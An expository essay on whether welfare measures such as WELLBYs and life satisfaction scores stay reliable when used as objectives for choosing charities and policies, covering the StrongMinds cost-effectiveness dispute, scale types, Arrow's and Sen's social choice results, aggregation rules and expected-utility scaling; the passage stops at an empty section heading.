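# The stability of welfare measurements used as objectives for optimisation

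## Welfare numbers and the ways they can be unstable

A welfare measure is a number that represents how well people's lives are going. Most such numbers come from surveys in which people report how satisfied they are with life, how they felt yesterday, or what they would pay for something that isn't sold in shops. Researchers have used the answers for decades to describe populations. Governments and grant-makers now also use them to choose between options, by estimating how far each would raise the number and funding the one that would raise it most. Choosing this way requires a more reliable number than describing does, and many welfare numbers change with the question, the analysis or the interpretation of the scale.

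*Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, compares charities by their cost per WELLBY. One WELLBY is a rise of one point on a 0 to 10 wellbeing question, for one person, for one year. StrongMinds, which runs group therapy for depression in Uganda and Zambia led by trained lay people, spends about $45 a patient and produces an estimated 1.80 WELLBYs, counting later years and the rest of the household. That is $24.77 per WELLBY, against $132.40 for GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, about $1,000 at a time. *Giving to others* advises donors who want to maximise impact to give only to the most cost-effective charity until it can no longer use the money well. If these two were the only candidates, such a donor would give everything to StrongMinds until that point, because it is 5.3 times as cost-effective, and nothing to GiveDirectly.

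That factor has changed a good deal. In October 2021 the Happier Lives Institute, the chapter authors' research group, estimated that StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, with a 95% interval from 4 to 24. By March 2023 the institute's estimate was 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 9.2 times as many as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, then redid the calculation and got 17 WELLBYs per $1,000. Both calculations start from the same fall in depression, measured in standard deviations.

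| Step | Original estimate | Reassessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial fall in depression (standard deviations) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Discounts for polite answers, publication bias and weaker delivery at scale | no separate discount | 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Multiplier for benefits to the household | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
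| Cost per patient | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

GiveWell's best guess is that therapy is still 2.3 times as cost-effective as cash. The ratio is 7.5 in its optimistic case and 0.4 in its pessimistic case, which would favour giving cash instead. The Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell’s assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) attributed GiveWell's reduction of the estimate to seven adjustments by researchers, not to new evidence. It accepted about half of the reduction as supported or at least plausible and rejected the rest. In November 2024 the institute revised its own figure to 40 WELLBYs per $1,000.

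### Objective, optimiser and proxy

An objective is the quantity that a decision procedure is meant to maximise. For the donor above, it is WELLBYs per dollar. An optimiser is any person, institution or program that picks the option with the highest value of the objective. The donor is an optimiser, and so is a civil servant who ranks policies by their effect on wellbeing. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives British departments instructions for doing this, from the first long list of options to the final evaluation.

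A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. Nobody can measure welfare directly, so in practice the objective is a proxy, and often a proxy for another proxy. For example, trials of therapy generally report depression scores, which evaluators convert into life satisfaction points as a proxy for welfare.

### The quantities in use

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, and each common measure fits one theory better than the others. Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, sets out the three standard theories. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experiences outweigh unpleasant ones. Desire theories hold that it goes well when people get what they want. Objective list theories hold that several things are good for a person, including some, such as knowledge, love and friendship, that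 do not reduce to pleasure or getting what one wants. Some philosophers add a fourth theory, that welfare consists in judging one's life as a whole favourably. Plant thinks this is really a desire theory, concerned with desires about one's whole life.

The life satisfaction score is a person's answer, usually from 0 to 10, to a question such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", the wording that British statisticians use. The Cantril ladder is similar, but asks people to place their life between the worst possible for them, at 0, and the best possible, at 10. Both fit the fourth theory most directly. They are also the most widely used in practice. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) notes that international rankings are based on them, and the OECD reports that close to 90% of its member countries collect life satisfaction data.

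Measures of momentary feeling suit the hedonist better. Interviewers ask people how happy, anxious or stressed they felt yesterday, or contact them during the day and ask how they feel at that moment. In the Day Reconstruction Method, respondents divide yesterday into episodes and recall how they felt in each. Stone and Krueger, in a chapter on progress in measuring subjective wellbeing, prefer reports about the moment or a single day, because people recalling longer periods tend to report a judgement rather than a feeling. They and the OECD (2025) guidelines also list a third component, eudaimonia, the sense that one's life has meaning and purpose, which could be an item on an objective list.

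Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay for a gain. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to go without the gain or to bear a loss. When a good has no market price, economists can estimate both through contingent valuation, which means surveying people about a hypothetical purchase or sale. The answers express preferences, so they belong with the desire theories. But because the answers are in money, a rich person can bid more for something they mildly want than a poor person can for something they urgently want.

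A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that people judge equally good. If people judge two years with some illness to be as good as one healthy year, those two years count as one QALY. Because the weights given to different states of health come from what people would choose, the QALY leans towards a desire theory. But it covers only health, so it also resembles an objective list with a single entry.

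The WELLBY relies on the theory of wellbeing behind the survey question it uses, which is usually about life satisfaction. Analysts add up everyone's scores, counting every individual equally and treating every point on the scale as equally valuable (What Works Wellbeing, 2020). British appraisals currently value one WELLBY at £15,920, according to Parkes, a wellbeing researcher at the London School of Economics.

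No single survey question measures welfare as objective list theories define it. The closest measure is a composite such as the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Someone has to choose the components and their weights, and *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* (Burger, Courchesne and colleagues, 2026) treats this discretion as a drawback of all such indices.

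### A steady number can be the wrong number

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than measurement noise. If the variance of the real differences is 3 and the variance of the noise is 1, reliability is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Validity is whether the score tracks what one wants to know about, and a reliable score can lack it. For example, adult height has near-perfect reliability but would be a very poor measure of welfare.

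Gross domestic product is a realistic example of this mistake. Statisticians in every country compile it by commonly accepted rules, so it is easy to compare across places and years. Burger and colleagues recount how people came to treat this measure of annual production as a measure of progress, though it mostly leaves out rest, informal care and unspoiled landscapes. They propose making life satisfaction, or something like it, the single headline number, partly because users of a dashboard of many indicators can pick whichever figures support their agenda.

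Life satisfaction also has a validity problem, which would remain even if everyone gave the same answer every time they were asked. To a hedonist, feeling satisfied with life is only one pleasant state among many, and Plant compares tracking it alone to caring only about people's happiness on Tuesdays. Plant leans towards hedonism, but his two main objections to the life satisfaction theory of welfare do not depend on it. First, the theory implies that people can change how well their lives are going at any time and for any reason, just by judging them differently. Second, it implies that infants and many animals have no welfare, because they cannot judge their lives as a whole. Parkes notes a related practical problem, that the WELLBY has had no parallel measure for children. Plant still regards life satisfaction surveys as useful, but not as the ideal measure.

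### Ordinal, cardinal and ratio scales

The WELLBY requires adding and dividing scores, which makes sense only on some types of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning. Someone who dips a hand into three bowls of water can label them 1 for cold, 2 for warm and 3 for hot, but the labels 1, 2 and 50 would record the same experience, so the difference between two labels has no meaning.

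On a cardinal scale, also called an interval scale, one can compare differences, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Celsius temperature is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where 68 is not twice 50. Length is on a ratio scale, which is a cardinal scale whose zero is also meaningful. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether one measures them in metres or feet.

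Answers to a life satisfaction question are at least ordinal, so someone who moves from 6 to 7 is reporting an improvement. The WELLBY requires a cardinal scale because it counts a move from 3 to 4 as equal to a move from 7 to 8.

Comparisons with life-saving programmes also need a meaningful zero. To value a death averted by the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, the Happier Lives Institute subtracted the neutral point (the level at which living is neither better nor worse for a person than not living) from average life satisfaction and multiplied the result by the years gained. GiveWell's account of the calculation uses an average satisfaction of 4.95, 50 extra years of life and a cost of $3,000 per death averted. With the neutral point at 0.5, this gives 74 WELLBYs per $1,000, or about 80 after small additions for grief and income. With the neutral point at 2, the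 total falls to about 56. The institute's figure for StrongMinds at the time was 77, so changing only the neutral point reversed the ranking of the two charities. The Happier Lives Institute complained that GiveWell had used the assumptions most favourable to saving lives without mentioning that other reasonable assumptions reverse the ranking.

### Four kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean several things, and a measure may pass one test and fail the next.

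Reliability is how stable answers are when a question is repeated. To test it, researchers ask the same people the same question twice, a fortnight apart, when little has changed in their lives, and see how closely the answers agree. Poor agreement is a serious problem when measuring one person's welfare, but it matters less when averaging over thousands of participants in a programme, because random errors largely cancel.

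Errors caused by a change of method do not readily cancel out. The method includes the wording and order of the questions, how interviewers reach people, and how analysts turn raw answers into a final figure. Stone and Krueger, citing work by Deaton, warn that a redesigned questionnaire or an inappropriate cue can disrupt a series of wellbeing data, and that such effects do not always average out. If an earlier question worsens everyone's mood, a larger sample will not remove the bias. The StrongMinds dispute shows how analysts' assumptions can also change the result. The Happier Lives Institute assumed that an improvement of one standard deviation in depression equals one standard deviation in life satisfaction, which it set at 2.17 points. GiveWell took off 10% because relief from depression may not carry over fully to life satisfaction, and a further 20% because depressed people's life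 satisfaction scores probably vary less. These adjustments reduce the figure to 1.56 points, or 28% less welfare from the same recovery.

A welfare figure can also change when the answers stay the same but the interpretation of the scale changes. Economists call the rule by which a person turns an inner state into a number the "reporting function", and nobody observes it directly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) separates two doubts from the question of validity. The first is whether a 6 means the same for two people, or for one person in two different years, and the second is whether the steps along the scale are equal. Surveying more people would not settle either doubt.

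A welfare measure is stable under optimisation if its scores still track welfare when people choose options because they score well. Goodhart's law is the tendency for that link to break. For example, patients who have just had free therapy may tell an interviewer what they think the interviewer hopes to hear, and GiveWell cuts the measured effect by a fifth to account for this. The bias does little harm in a survey that only describes a population, but a grant-maker who searches dozens of programmes for the largest rise in scores is more likely to pick one where the bias is large. Thin evidence raises a similar worry. The lowest cost per WELLBY in the list by Plant and colleagues, $9.23, is for a campaign against lead exposure in Ghana, and that estimate rests on two non-experimental studies with 947 people in total. The figure may well be right, but a donor who strictly follows the ranking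 gives everything to that campaign.

### Why an optimiser needs more than a researcher

A researcher often needs only the sign of an effect, such as whether losing a job lowers life satisfaction or whether therapy raises it. An optimiser with a limited budget has to choose the most helpful of several options already known to help, so it needs the relative sizes of their effects.

Suppose a council can afford only one of two programmes. The first would raise 100 people from 3 to 5 on the life satisfaction scale, and the second would raise 150 people from 7 to 8. If all steps on the scale are equal, the programmes add 200 and 150 points, and the council picks the first. If the step from 7 to 8 is really 1.5 times as large as each lower step, the totals become 200 and 225, and the council picks the second. Both programmes do good in either case, so a researcher who had asked only whether they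 work would reach the same conclusion.

Published results behave similarly to this example. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers and calculated how uneven the steps of the scale would have to be to overturn each one. Signs and statistical significance largely held up, but relative magnitudes did not. For instance, the rate at which extra income makes up for unemployment varied substantially even when the steps were only mildly uneven. An optimiser relies on such rates when it weighs a job scheme against a tax cut.

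How much instability an optimiser can tolerate depends on the gap between the leading options and on whether an error affects both of them. In 2023, StrongMinds's lead over cash was wide enough that it stayed ahead under GiveWell's best guess. The gap is far smaller between StrongMinds and Friendship Bench, a charity that offers similar therapy in Zimbabwe. Plant and colleagues estimate $24.77 per WELLBY for StrongMinds and $20.61 for Friendship Bench. A mistake in converting depression into life satisfaction would shift both figures by the same proportion and preserve their order, but a mistake about one charity's patients, their households or its costs could reverse it. The estimated cost of treating a StrongMinds patient has fallen from $170 to $105 to $45 in successive calculations, and a further drop to $37 would put StrongMinds ahead of Friendship Bench.

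## What adding up welfare requires of the numbers

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen developed a general method for finding which errors of scale can reverse a ranking. The method tests a rule for ranking options, such as choosing the highest total, by changing the scale of the welfare numbers without changing anybody's life. If the ranking changes, anyone who uses the rule needs a reason to trust the original scale over the altered one.

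Suppose an optimiser that maximises total welfare has to choose between two options. Option X gives Ann a welfare of 8 and Ben a welfare of 4, for a total of 12. Option Y gives Ann 5 and Ben 6, for a total of 11, so the optimiser picks X. But if one of Ben's points stands for as much welfare as two of Ann's, both of his scores have to be doubled to put them on her scale. The totals then become 16 for X and 17 for Y, and the optimiser picks Y.

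The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison that welfare numbers might support. Level comparisons concern who is better off, unit comparisons concern the relative size of gains and losses, and zero comparisons concern whether someone's welfare is above, at or below zero. A comparison is meaningful only if it comes out the same on every scale that records the facts equally well. Suppose that in moving from outcome Y to outcome X, Ann gains 3 and Ben loses 2, so her gain is 1.5 times his loss. If Ben's numbers are all doubled, he loses 4, and her gain is only 0.75 times his loss. If both scales record Ben's welfare equally well, it is not meaningful to say that Ann gains more than Ben loses, or that she gains less.

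### Arrow's impossibility theorem

Sen was extending the work of Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 framework used much less information. In it, welfare is ordinal and is not compared between people. Ann's 8 and 5 mean only that X is better for her than Y, and she could just as well have written 100 and 1.

Arrow wanted a rule that turns individual rankings into one overall ranking. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) sets out Arrow's four conditions. The rule must work whatever the individual rankings are. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank the preferred option higher. And there must be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions.

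The proof is short for two people. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) shows that the condition about pairs of options, combined with a slightly stronger version of the unanimity condition, makes the labels of the options irrelevant. So whenever Ann prefers one option and Ben prefers the other, the conflict must be settled in the same way. If Ann's preference always prevails, she is a dictator, and if Ben's always does, he is. The only other possibility is that every such conflict is a tie.

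Treating these disagreements as ties doesn't work either. If we add an option Z that gives Ann 9 and Ben 5, Ann prefers both X and Z to Y, while Ben prefers Y to both. X and Z therefore each tie with Y, so they must tie with each other. But Z is better than X for both people, so the rule must also rank Z above X, which is a contradiction.

The additional rules available to larger groups also fail. Under majority voting, for example, if three people rank three options as x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, a majority prefers x to y, a majority prefers y to z, and a majority prefers z to x, so there is no overall ranking.

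Sen showed that a cardinal scale for each person does not solve the problem, even though it records the size of gains as well as their direction. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give the algebra in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. The rule may use only two scores per person to rank X and Y, and stretching and shifting a scale can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying Ben's 4 and 6 by 49.5 and subtracting 197 gives 1 and 100. A gap has a size only relative to another of the same person's gaps, which requires a third score, or to someone else's gap, which requires a comparison between people. This is a serious problem for the WELLBY because, even if the steps on each respondent's scale were equal, adding their answers would still require one person's step to equal another's.

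D'Aspremont and Gevers found that sharing an arbitrary starting point doesn't help either if people's scales don't share a unit. We may then add the same amount to everyone's scores and multiply each person's scores by their own factor. If we add 1 to all four scores, double Ben's, and subtract 1 from all four, Ann's scores return to 8 and 5, but Ben's become 9 and 13. Halving Ben's scores gives 4.5 and 6.5, half a point above his original 4 and 6. Repeating these steps moves Ben's scale as far as we like relative to Ann's, so the shared starting point adds no information about how their scores compare.

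All of these cases lack information that connects one person's welfare with another's. Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002) reach a similar diagnosis in *The Informational Basis of the Theory of Fair Allocation*. They argue that theories of fair allocation may escape Arrow's result because they use a wider range of information. Many economists had thought these theories escaped it because they pick out a set of fair options instead of ranking every option.

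### Comparable gains lead to the sum

Now suppose that gains and losses can be compared between people but levels cannot. One may then add a different constant to each person's scores, but any multiplier must be the same for everyone. d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that, in this case, the sum is the only rule that satisfies the condition about pairs, the stronger unanimity condition and anonymity (swapping people's names makes no difference). Harsanyi derived the sum from rational choice under risk instead.

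Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) give a proof in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that we can illustrate with Ann and Ben. It starts by adding an option W, which gives Ann 5.5 and Ben 6.5, the same total as X.

1. Swap the two names in W, so that Ann has 6.5 and Ben 5.5. By anonymity this is exactly as good as W.
2. Subtract 6.5 from Ann's scores and 4 from Ben's, in both X and the swapped W. If only gains are comparable, this changes nothing of substance. X becomes 1.5 for Ann and 0 for Ben, and the swapped W becomes 0 for Ann and 1.5 for Ben.
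3. These are mirror images, so by anonymity they are equally good. Therefore X is as good as W.
4. W is better than Y for both people, with 5.5 against 5 and 6.5 against 6. Therefore X is better than Y.

The same steps work for any two options, so the rule must rank them by total welfare. Roberts notes that without anonymity, the conditions also allow weighted sums, in which some people's welfare counts for more than others'.

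The result is partly reassuring for people who maximise survey scores. If Ben always answers one point too high, the extra point is included in his score under both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But if he uses a wider stretch of the scale than Ann for the same range of feelings, the sum gives his gains too much weight, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

To add up welfare, unit comparability must also cover the sizes of gains and losses, not just their order. Roberts considers a case in which one person gains more from a change than each of two others loses. Suppose Ann gains, and Ben and Cara lose 2 points each. If Ann gains 3 points, the total falls by 1, and if she gains 5, it rises by 1, although the order of the three changes is the same in both cases. Roberts explains that one can often recover sizes from a ranking of gains, by finding another option in which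 Ben's gain exactly matches Cara's loss and building up from there. This method requires plenty of other options to compare with, so the result depends partly on "irrelevant" options.

The exchange rate between people also doesn't need to be exact. X beats Y as long as one of Ben's points is worth less than 1.5 of Ann's, because Ann's gain of 3 points then outweighs Ben's loss of 2. Sen proposed ranking two options only when every plausible exchange rate gives the same answer. In his example, we can safely say that Nero's enjoyment of the burning of Rome was outweighed by the combined suffering of the other Romans, without knowing precisely how their feelings compare. An optimiser that ranks this way will sometimes have no single best option.

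### Comparable levels lead to the worst-off rule

The opposite case is an ordinal scale that everyone shares, which shows who is better off but not by how much. This is enough for maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person is better off. Under X the worst-off person is Ben at 4, and under Y it is Ann at 5, so Y wins. Adding 3 to both of Ben's scores reverses the result, because the worst-off person is then Ben at 7 under X and still Ann at 5 under Y. The ranking by sum doesn't change, because X still leads by one point, 15 to 14.

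Uneven steps have the reverse effect. Suppose everyone who answers 4 is so badly off that a better scale would put them at 2. The totals become 10 for X and 11 for Y, so the sum now favours Y. The worst-off rule already picked Y and still does. Uneven steps like those that changed relative magnitudes in Kaiser and Lepinteur's reproductions cannot affect the worst-off rule, provided they are uneven in the same way for everyone.

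Under maximin, two options tie whenever their worst-off people are equally badly off. A refinement called leximin then compares the next worst off, and so on until there is a difference. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin from level comparability, together with the conditions they had used for the sum and two others. The first is that people unaffected by a choice should have no influence on it. The second only rules out the reverse of leximin, which gives priority to the best off.

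Leximin is an extreme rule because it uses so little information. If the worst-off person prefers one option, everybody else prefers another, and that person would be worst off either way, leximin selects the option that person prefers, however many others lose and however slight the benefit. Without comparable units, the sizes of benefits and losses can't be compared, so the rule can't be moderated by weighing one against the other.

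Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers for groups of three or more. Even if levels and units are both comparable, a rule that meets the other conditions must either be leximin or agree with the sum whenever the totals differ. Roberts gives an example in which a planner with this information cannot mind inequality more as it grows. Suppose the planner thinks that 10 for each of two people is exactly as good as 8 for one and 14 for the other. Halving or doubling the distances from 10 only changes the scale, so the planner must also accept 9 and 12, or 6 and 18, as equally good.

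### Rules that need a meaningful zero

Many people want a compromise in which a gain counts for more the worse off the recipient is, but large enough gains to the better off can still outweigh smaller gains to the worse off. The usual way to do this is to raise each person's welfare to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. With square roots, X scores √8 + √4 = 4.83 and Y scores √5 + √6 = 4.69, so X still ranks above Y.

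Multiplying everyone's scores by the same factor never changes this ranking, but subtracting 4 from everyone's scores does. X becomes √4 + √0 = 2.00 and Y becomes √1 + √2 = 2.41, so Y now ranks higher, even though nobody has gained or lost relative to anybody else. The power form therefore needs a meaningful zero. Blackorby and Bossert give the general result that, for three or more people, if the numbers have only a common unit and a true zero, a rule that varies smoothly with welfare and satisfies the other conditions must be a sum of powers, with the plain sum as a special case.

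Lives below zero cause problems for these rules. Negative numbers have no real square root, so the standard version takes the root of the distance below zero and puts a minus sign in front. Lifting someone from −9 to −4 then changes their contribution from −3 to −2, which raises the total by 1. Lifting someone from −1 to 0 also raises it by 1. A one-point gain for the person at −1 therefore counts as much as a five-point gain for the person at −9, which is the opposite of priority to the worse off. The only version in this family that never favours inequality adds up ordinary scores but multiplies those below zero by a fixed extra weight. Blackorby and colleagues credit this finding to Blackorby and Donaldson (1982), in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*.

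Another priority rule works without a true zero but needs a unit of fixed size. It adds up −e^(−u), where u is each person's welfare. On the original scores, Y ranks above X, with −0.009 against −0.019. If every score is divided by ten, as when converting a 0 to 10 scale into a 0 to 1 scale, X ranks above Y, with −1.12 against −1.16.

Nebel (2023) argues in *Ethics without numbers* that the rescaling test rules out too much. Doubling all the scores could mean that the same lives now appear on a finer scale, or that everyone really has twice as much welfare, and the test requires a rule to treat both alike. Sen himself noted this in 1977. The exponential rule supports Nebel's objection. Its full form is −e^(−γu), where γ is a constant, so anyone who divides the scores by ten can multiply γ by ten and get the original ranking back. The reversal occurs only when someone changes the scale without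 adjusting γ. If only Ben's scores are doubled, however, there is no constant to adjust unless someone already knows how Ben's points convert into Ann's.

The product of people's scores differs from the other rules because it needs a zero for each person but no common unit. X has a product of 8 × 4 = 32 and Y has 5 × 6 = 30. Doubling Ben's scores leaves X ahead, by 64 to 60, but subtracting 3 from them puts Y ahead, because X then has 8 × 1 = 8 and Y has 5 × 3 = 15. The product is therefore a possible rule for someone who knows when each person's welfare is zero but does not know how their units compare. It only makes sense while everyone is above zero. If Ann is at −2 and Ben at −3, the product is 6, and making them both worse off, at −4 and −5, raises it to 20.

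### The neutral point

When every option involves the same people, total and average welfare rank the options identically, and neither requires a meaningful zero point on the welfare scale. The total does require one when a choice affects how many people there are, as decisions about lifesaving and family planning do.

Suppose one option leads to 10 people at welfare 5 and another to 8 people at welfare 6. The totals are 50 and 48, so the larger population ranks higher. These totals assume that the neutral point, the welfare level at which a life adds nothing to the total, is 0. If the neutral point is 2, then 2 must be subtracted from each person's welfare. The totals become 10 × 3 = 30 and 8 × 4 = 32, and the smaller population ranks higher. The ranking switches at a neutral point of 1, where both totals are 40. The disputed ranking of StrongMinds and bed nets depended on the same subtraction.

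Blackorby and colleagues follow the convention in population ethics of assigning zero to a neutral life. A fully informed, rational and self-interested person whose life as a whole fell below zero would prefer to have had none of their experiences. This definition covers whole lifetimes, whereas the WELLBY counts one year at a time, so applying it to a yearly survey score is a further step. The convention also doesn't identify which lives are neutral, and Nebel objects that it is unclear how choosing a zero in this way differs from simply assuming a more informative scale. Researchers have to survey people to find out where the neutral point falls on a life satisfaction scale.

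Some philosophers and economists also use a critical level, which is the welfare a new life must reach before its existence makes the world better. The critical level can be higher than the neutral point. With a neutral point of 0 and a critical level of 2, the calculation again gives 30 and 32, but for a different reason. Adding a life at 1 would count as a loss even though that life would be worth living for the person who has it.

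Ranking options by average welfare does not require knowing where the neutral point lies, because an average of 6 is higher than an average of 5 wherever that point is. But comparing averages across different populations requires welfare levels to be comparable between people, because shifting one person's scale up or down changes the average only in options where that person exists, which can change the ranking. Averaging also implies that adding a happy person makes things worse whenever that person is less happy than the average.

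The table collects what each rule needs. The first five rows use Ann and Ben, and the last uses the two populations.

| Rule | Comparisons it needs | Changes of scale it survives | Original verdict | A change that reverses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Units | A separate shift for each person; the same stretch for everyone | X, 12 to 11 | Double Ben's scores: Y, 17 to 16 |
| Average, same people | Units | As for the sum | X, 6 to 5.5 | Double Ben's scores: Y, 8.5 to 8 |
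| Worst-off first | Levels | Any relabelling that keeps the order and is the same for everyone | Y, 5 to 4 | Add 3 to Ben's scores: X, 7 to 5 |
| Product, all scores positive | A true zero for each person | A separate stretch for each person | X, 32 to 30 | Subtract 3 from Ben's scores: Y, 15 to 8 |
| Priority to the worse off (square roots) | Units, levels and a true zero | The same stretch for everyone | X, 4.83 to 4.69 | Subtract 4 from all scores: Y, 2.41 to 2.00 |
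| Total, populations of different size | Units, levels and the neutral point | The same stretch for everyone | 10 people at 5, 50 to 48 | Put the neutral point at 2: 8 people at 6, 32 to 30 |

### Objections that perfect measurement would leave standing

If someone solved all of these problems and could measure everyone's welfare on a single scale with a common unit and a true zero, the worry that Ben's points might not match Ann's would disappear, but so would one of the better arguments for the sum. Blackorby and colleagues favour the sum over priority rules partly because priority rules require information that is hard to justify, and with perfect numbers a planner could apply any rule in the table. The remaining disagreement would be an ethical one about whether adding up welfare is the right thing to do.

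Critics of utilitarianism, most famously John Rawls, object that it ignores the separateness of persons. Someone who gives up 2 points of welfare this year for 3 points next year is being prudent, because the same person loses and gains. When a planner moves from Y to X, Ben loses the 2 points and Ann gains the 3. Blackorby and colleagues prove that outcomes must be ranked by total welfare if a point of welfare is equally good whoever receives it and a change that makes everyone better off is an improvement. The critics reject the first of these assumptions. The proof uses no assumption about scales, so better measurement could not weaken their objection.

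A utilitarian can reply that this assumption is impartiality, since it gives Ben's loss the same weight as an equal loss to anyone else. Nearly every public decision also leaves some people worse off for the sake of others. The worst-off rule does so too, since Ann loses 3 points when Y is chosen over X. The separateness of persons is therefore a reason to ask what justifies a loss, but it doesn't by itself support any particular rival rule.

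A more specific complaint is that the sum gives no extra weight to the worse off. It is the same whether Ann has 8 and Ben has 4 or each has 6. Utilitarians usually answer that they have good reason to care about inequality of income, if not of welfare, because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, maximising the sum then means giving equal incomes to two people who differ only in name. The answer works less well when people differ in other ways. If an illness means that Ben gets little welfare from each pound, maximising the sum can mean giving him less money than Ann, though he is already worse off.

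Someone who finds this unacceptable can switch to a priority rule, but must then decide how much priority to give the worse off. Adding up the square roots of welfare still favours X. Adding up −1/u, which gives the worse off more priority, favours Y, with a total of −0.367 against −0.375 for X. With perfect measurement we would know that Ben is at 4 under X, but not how much more his next point should count than Ann's.

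The objection from rights applies to every rule in the table, since all of them rank options by welfare alone. Sen's best-known example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each has the right to decide about his own reading, then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so adding the unanimity condition makes the ranking circular. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and even a minimal set of individual rights.

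The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two common responses to Sen's paradox: setting aside meddlesome preferences, such as Prude's about what Lewd reads, and denying that Sen's condition captures what a right is. Defenders of welfare-based rules also argue that if one option is better than another, it ought to be better for somebody, or else choosing it is an empty gesture. Blackorby and Bossert take this argument from Robert Goodin. On this view liberty matters because it makes people's lives go better, so a good measure of welfare should include it, which is a demanding requirement. A life satisfaction score, for example, includes liberty only as far as losing it makes people answer with a lower number.

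Even if a welfare measure fully included liberty, a large enough gain to others would outweigh one person's loss of it. People who see rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person will want to rule out options that violate those rights before adding up welfare. Blackorby and colleagues allow for something similar, accepting that respect for autonomy can narrow the set of options. The alternative is to weigh rights and welfare together in a single ranking, which places further requirements on the welfare numbers. Roberts shows that, without the unanimity condition, a planner cannot combine welfare with other considerations unless levels of welfare are comparable between people.

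## Where cardinal and comparable welfare could come from

Adding up people's welfare requires a scale with equal steps and a unit that means the same for everyone. Economists have mostly tried to derive the equal steps from the risks people are willing to take. They have tried to find a common unit by imagining being someone else, by rescaling the numbers statistically, and by using the smallest differences people can perceive.

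### Numbers from gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a cardinal scale from a person's ranking, provided that the person ranks lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes. A lottery here is any option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities. The ranking must also satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
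- Transitivity: someone who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: someone who prefers L to M also prefers a 30% chance of L to a 30% chance of M, if the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.

Suppose working as a vet is the best outcome for Ann and unemployment is the worst. We score them 1 and 0. To score office work, we offer her a choice between office work for certain and a gamble that makes her a vet with probability p and unemployed otherwise. By continuity, there is some p at which she is indifferent. If that p is 0.7, office work scores 0.7. Health economists score states of health the same way, with a procedure called the standard gamble.

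These scores also predict how Ann ranks other lotteries. Suppose shop work scores 0.2, and someone offers her a coin toss between office work and shop work. Independence lets us replace each job with the gamble she finds equally good. The coin toss then becomes a chance of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 of working as a vet, and unemployment otherwise. So she would choose the coin toss over the certainty of a job that scores 0.4. A lottery's average score, called its expected utility, always equals its equivalent chance of the best outcome, so she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

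The scale is unique except for its zero and its unit. Let u be Ann's scores and let v be any other set of scores whose averages rank her lotteries correctly. Office work is exactly as good as the gamble, so v(office) = 0.7 × v(vet) + 0.3 × v(unemployed), which equals v(unemployed) + 0.7 × [v(vet) − v(unemployed)]. The same equation holds for every outcome, with that outcome's u in place of 0.7. So v = a + bu, where a is v(unemployed) and b is the gap in v between the best and worst outcomes. On every such scale, the step from unemployment to office work is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the step from office work to being a vet.

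People often break the independence axiom. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing scores 0 and $5 million scores 1, the first choice means that $1 million scores more than 10/11, and the second means that it scores less. No scale fits both choices, so the score an interviewer gets depends on which gamble they offer.

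### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

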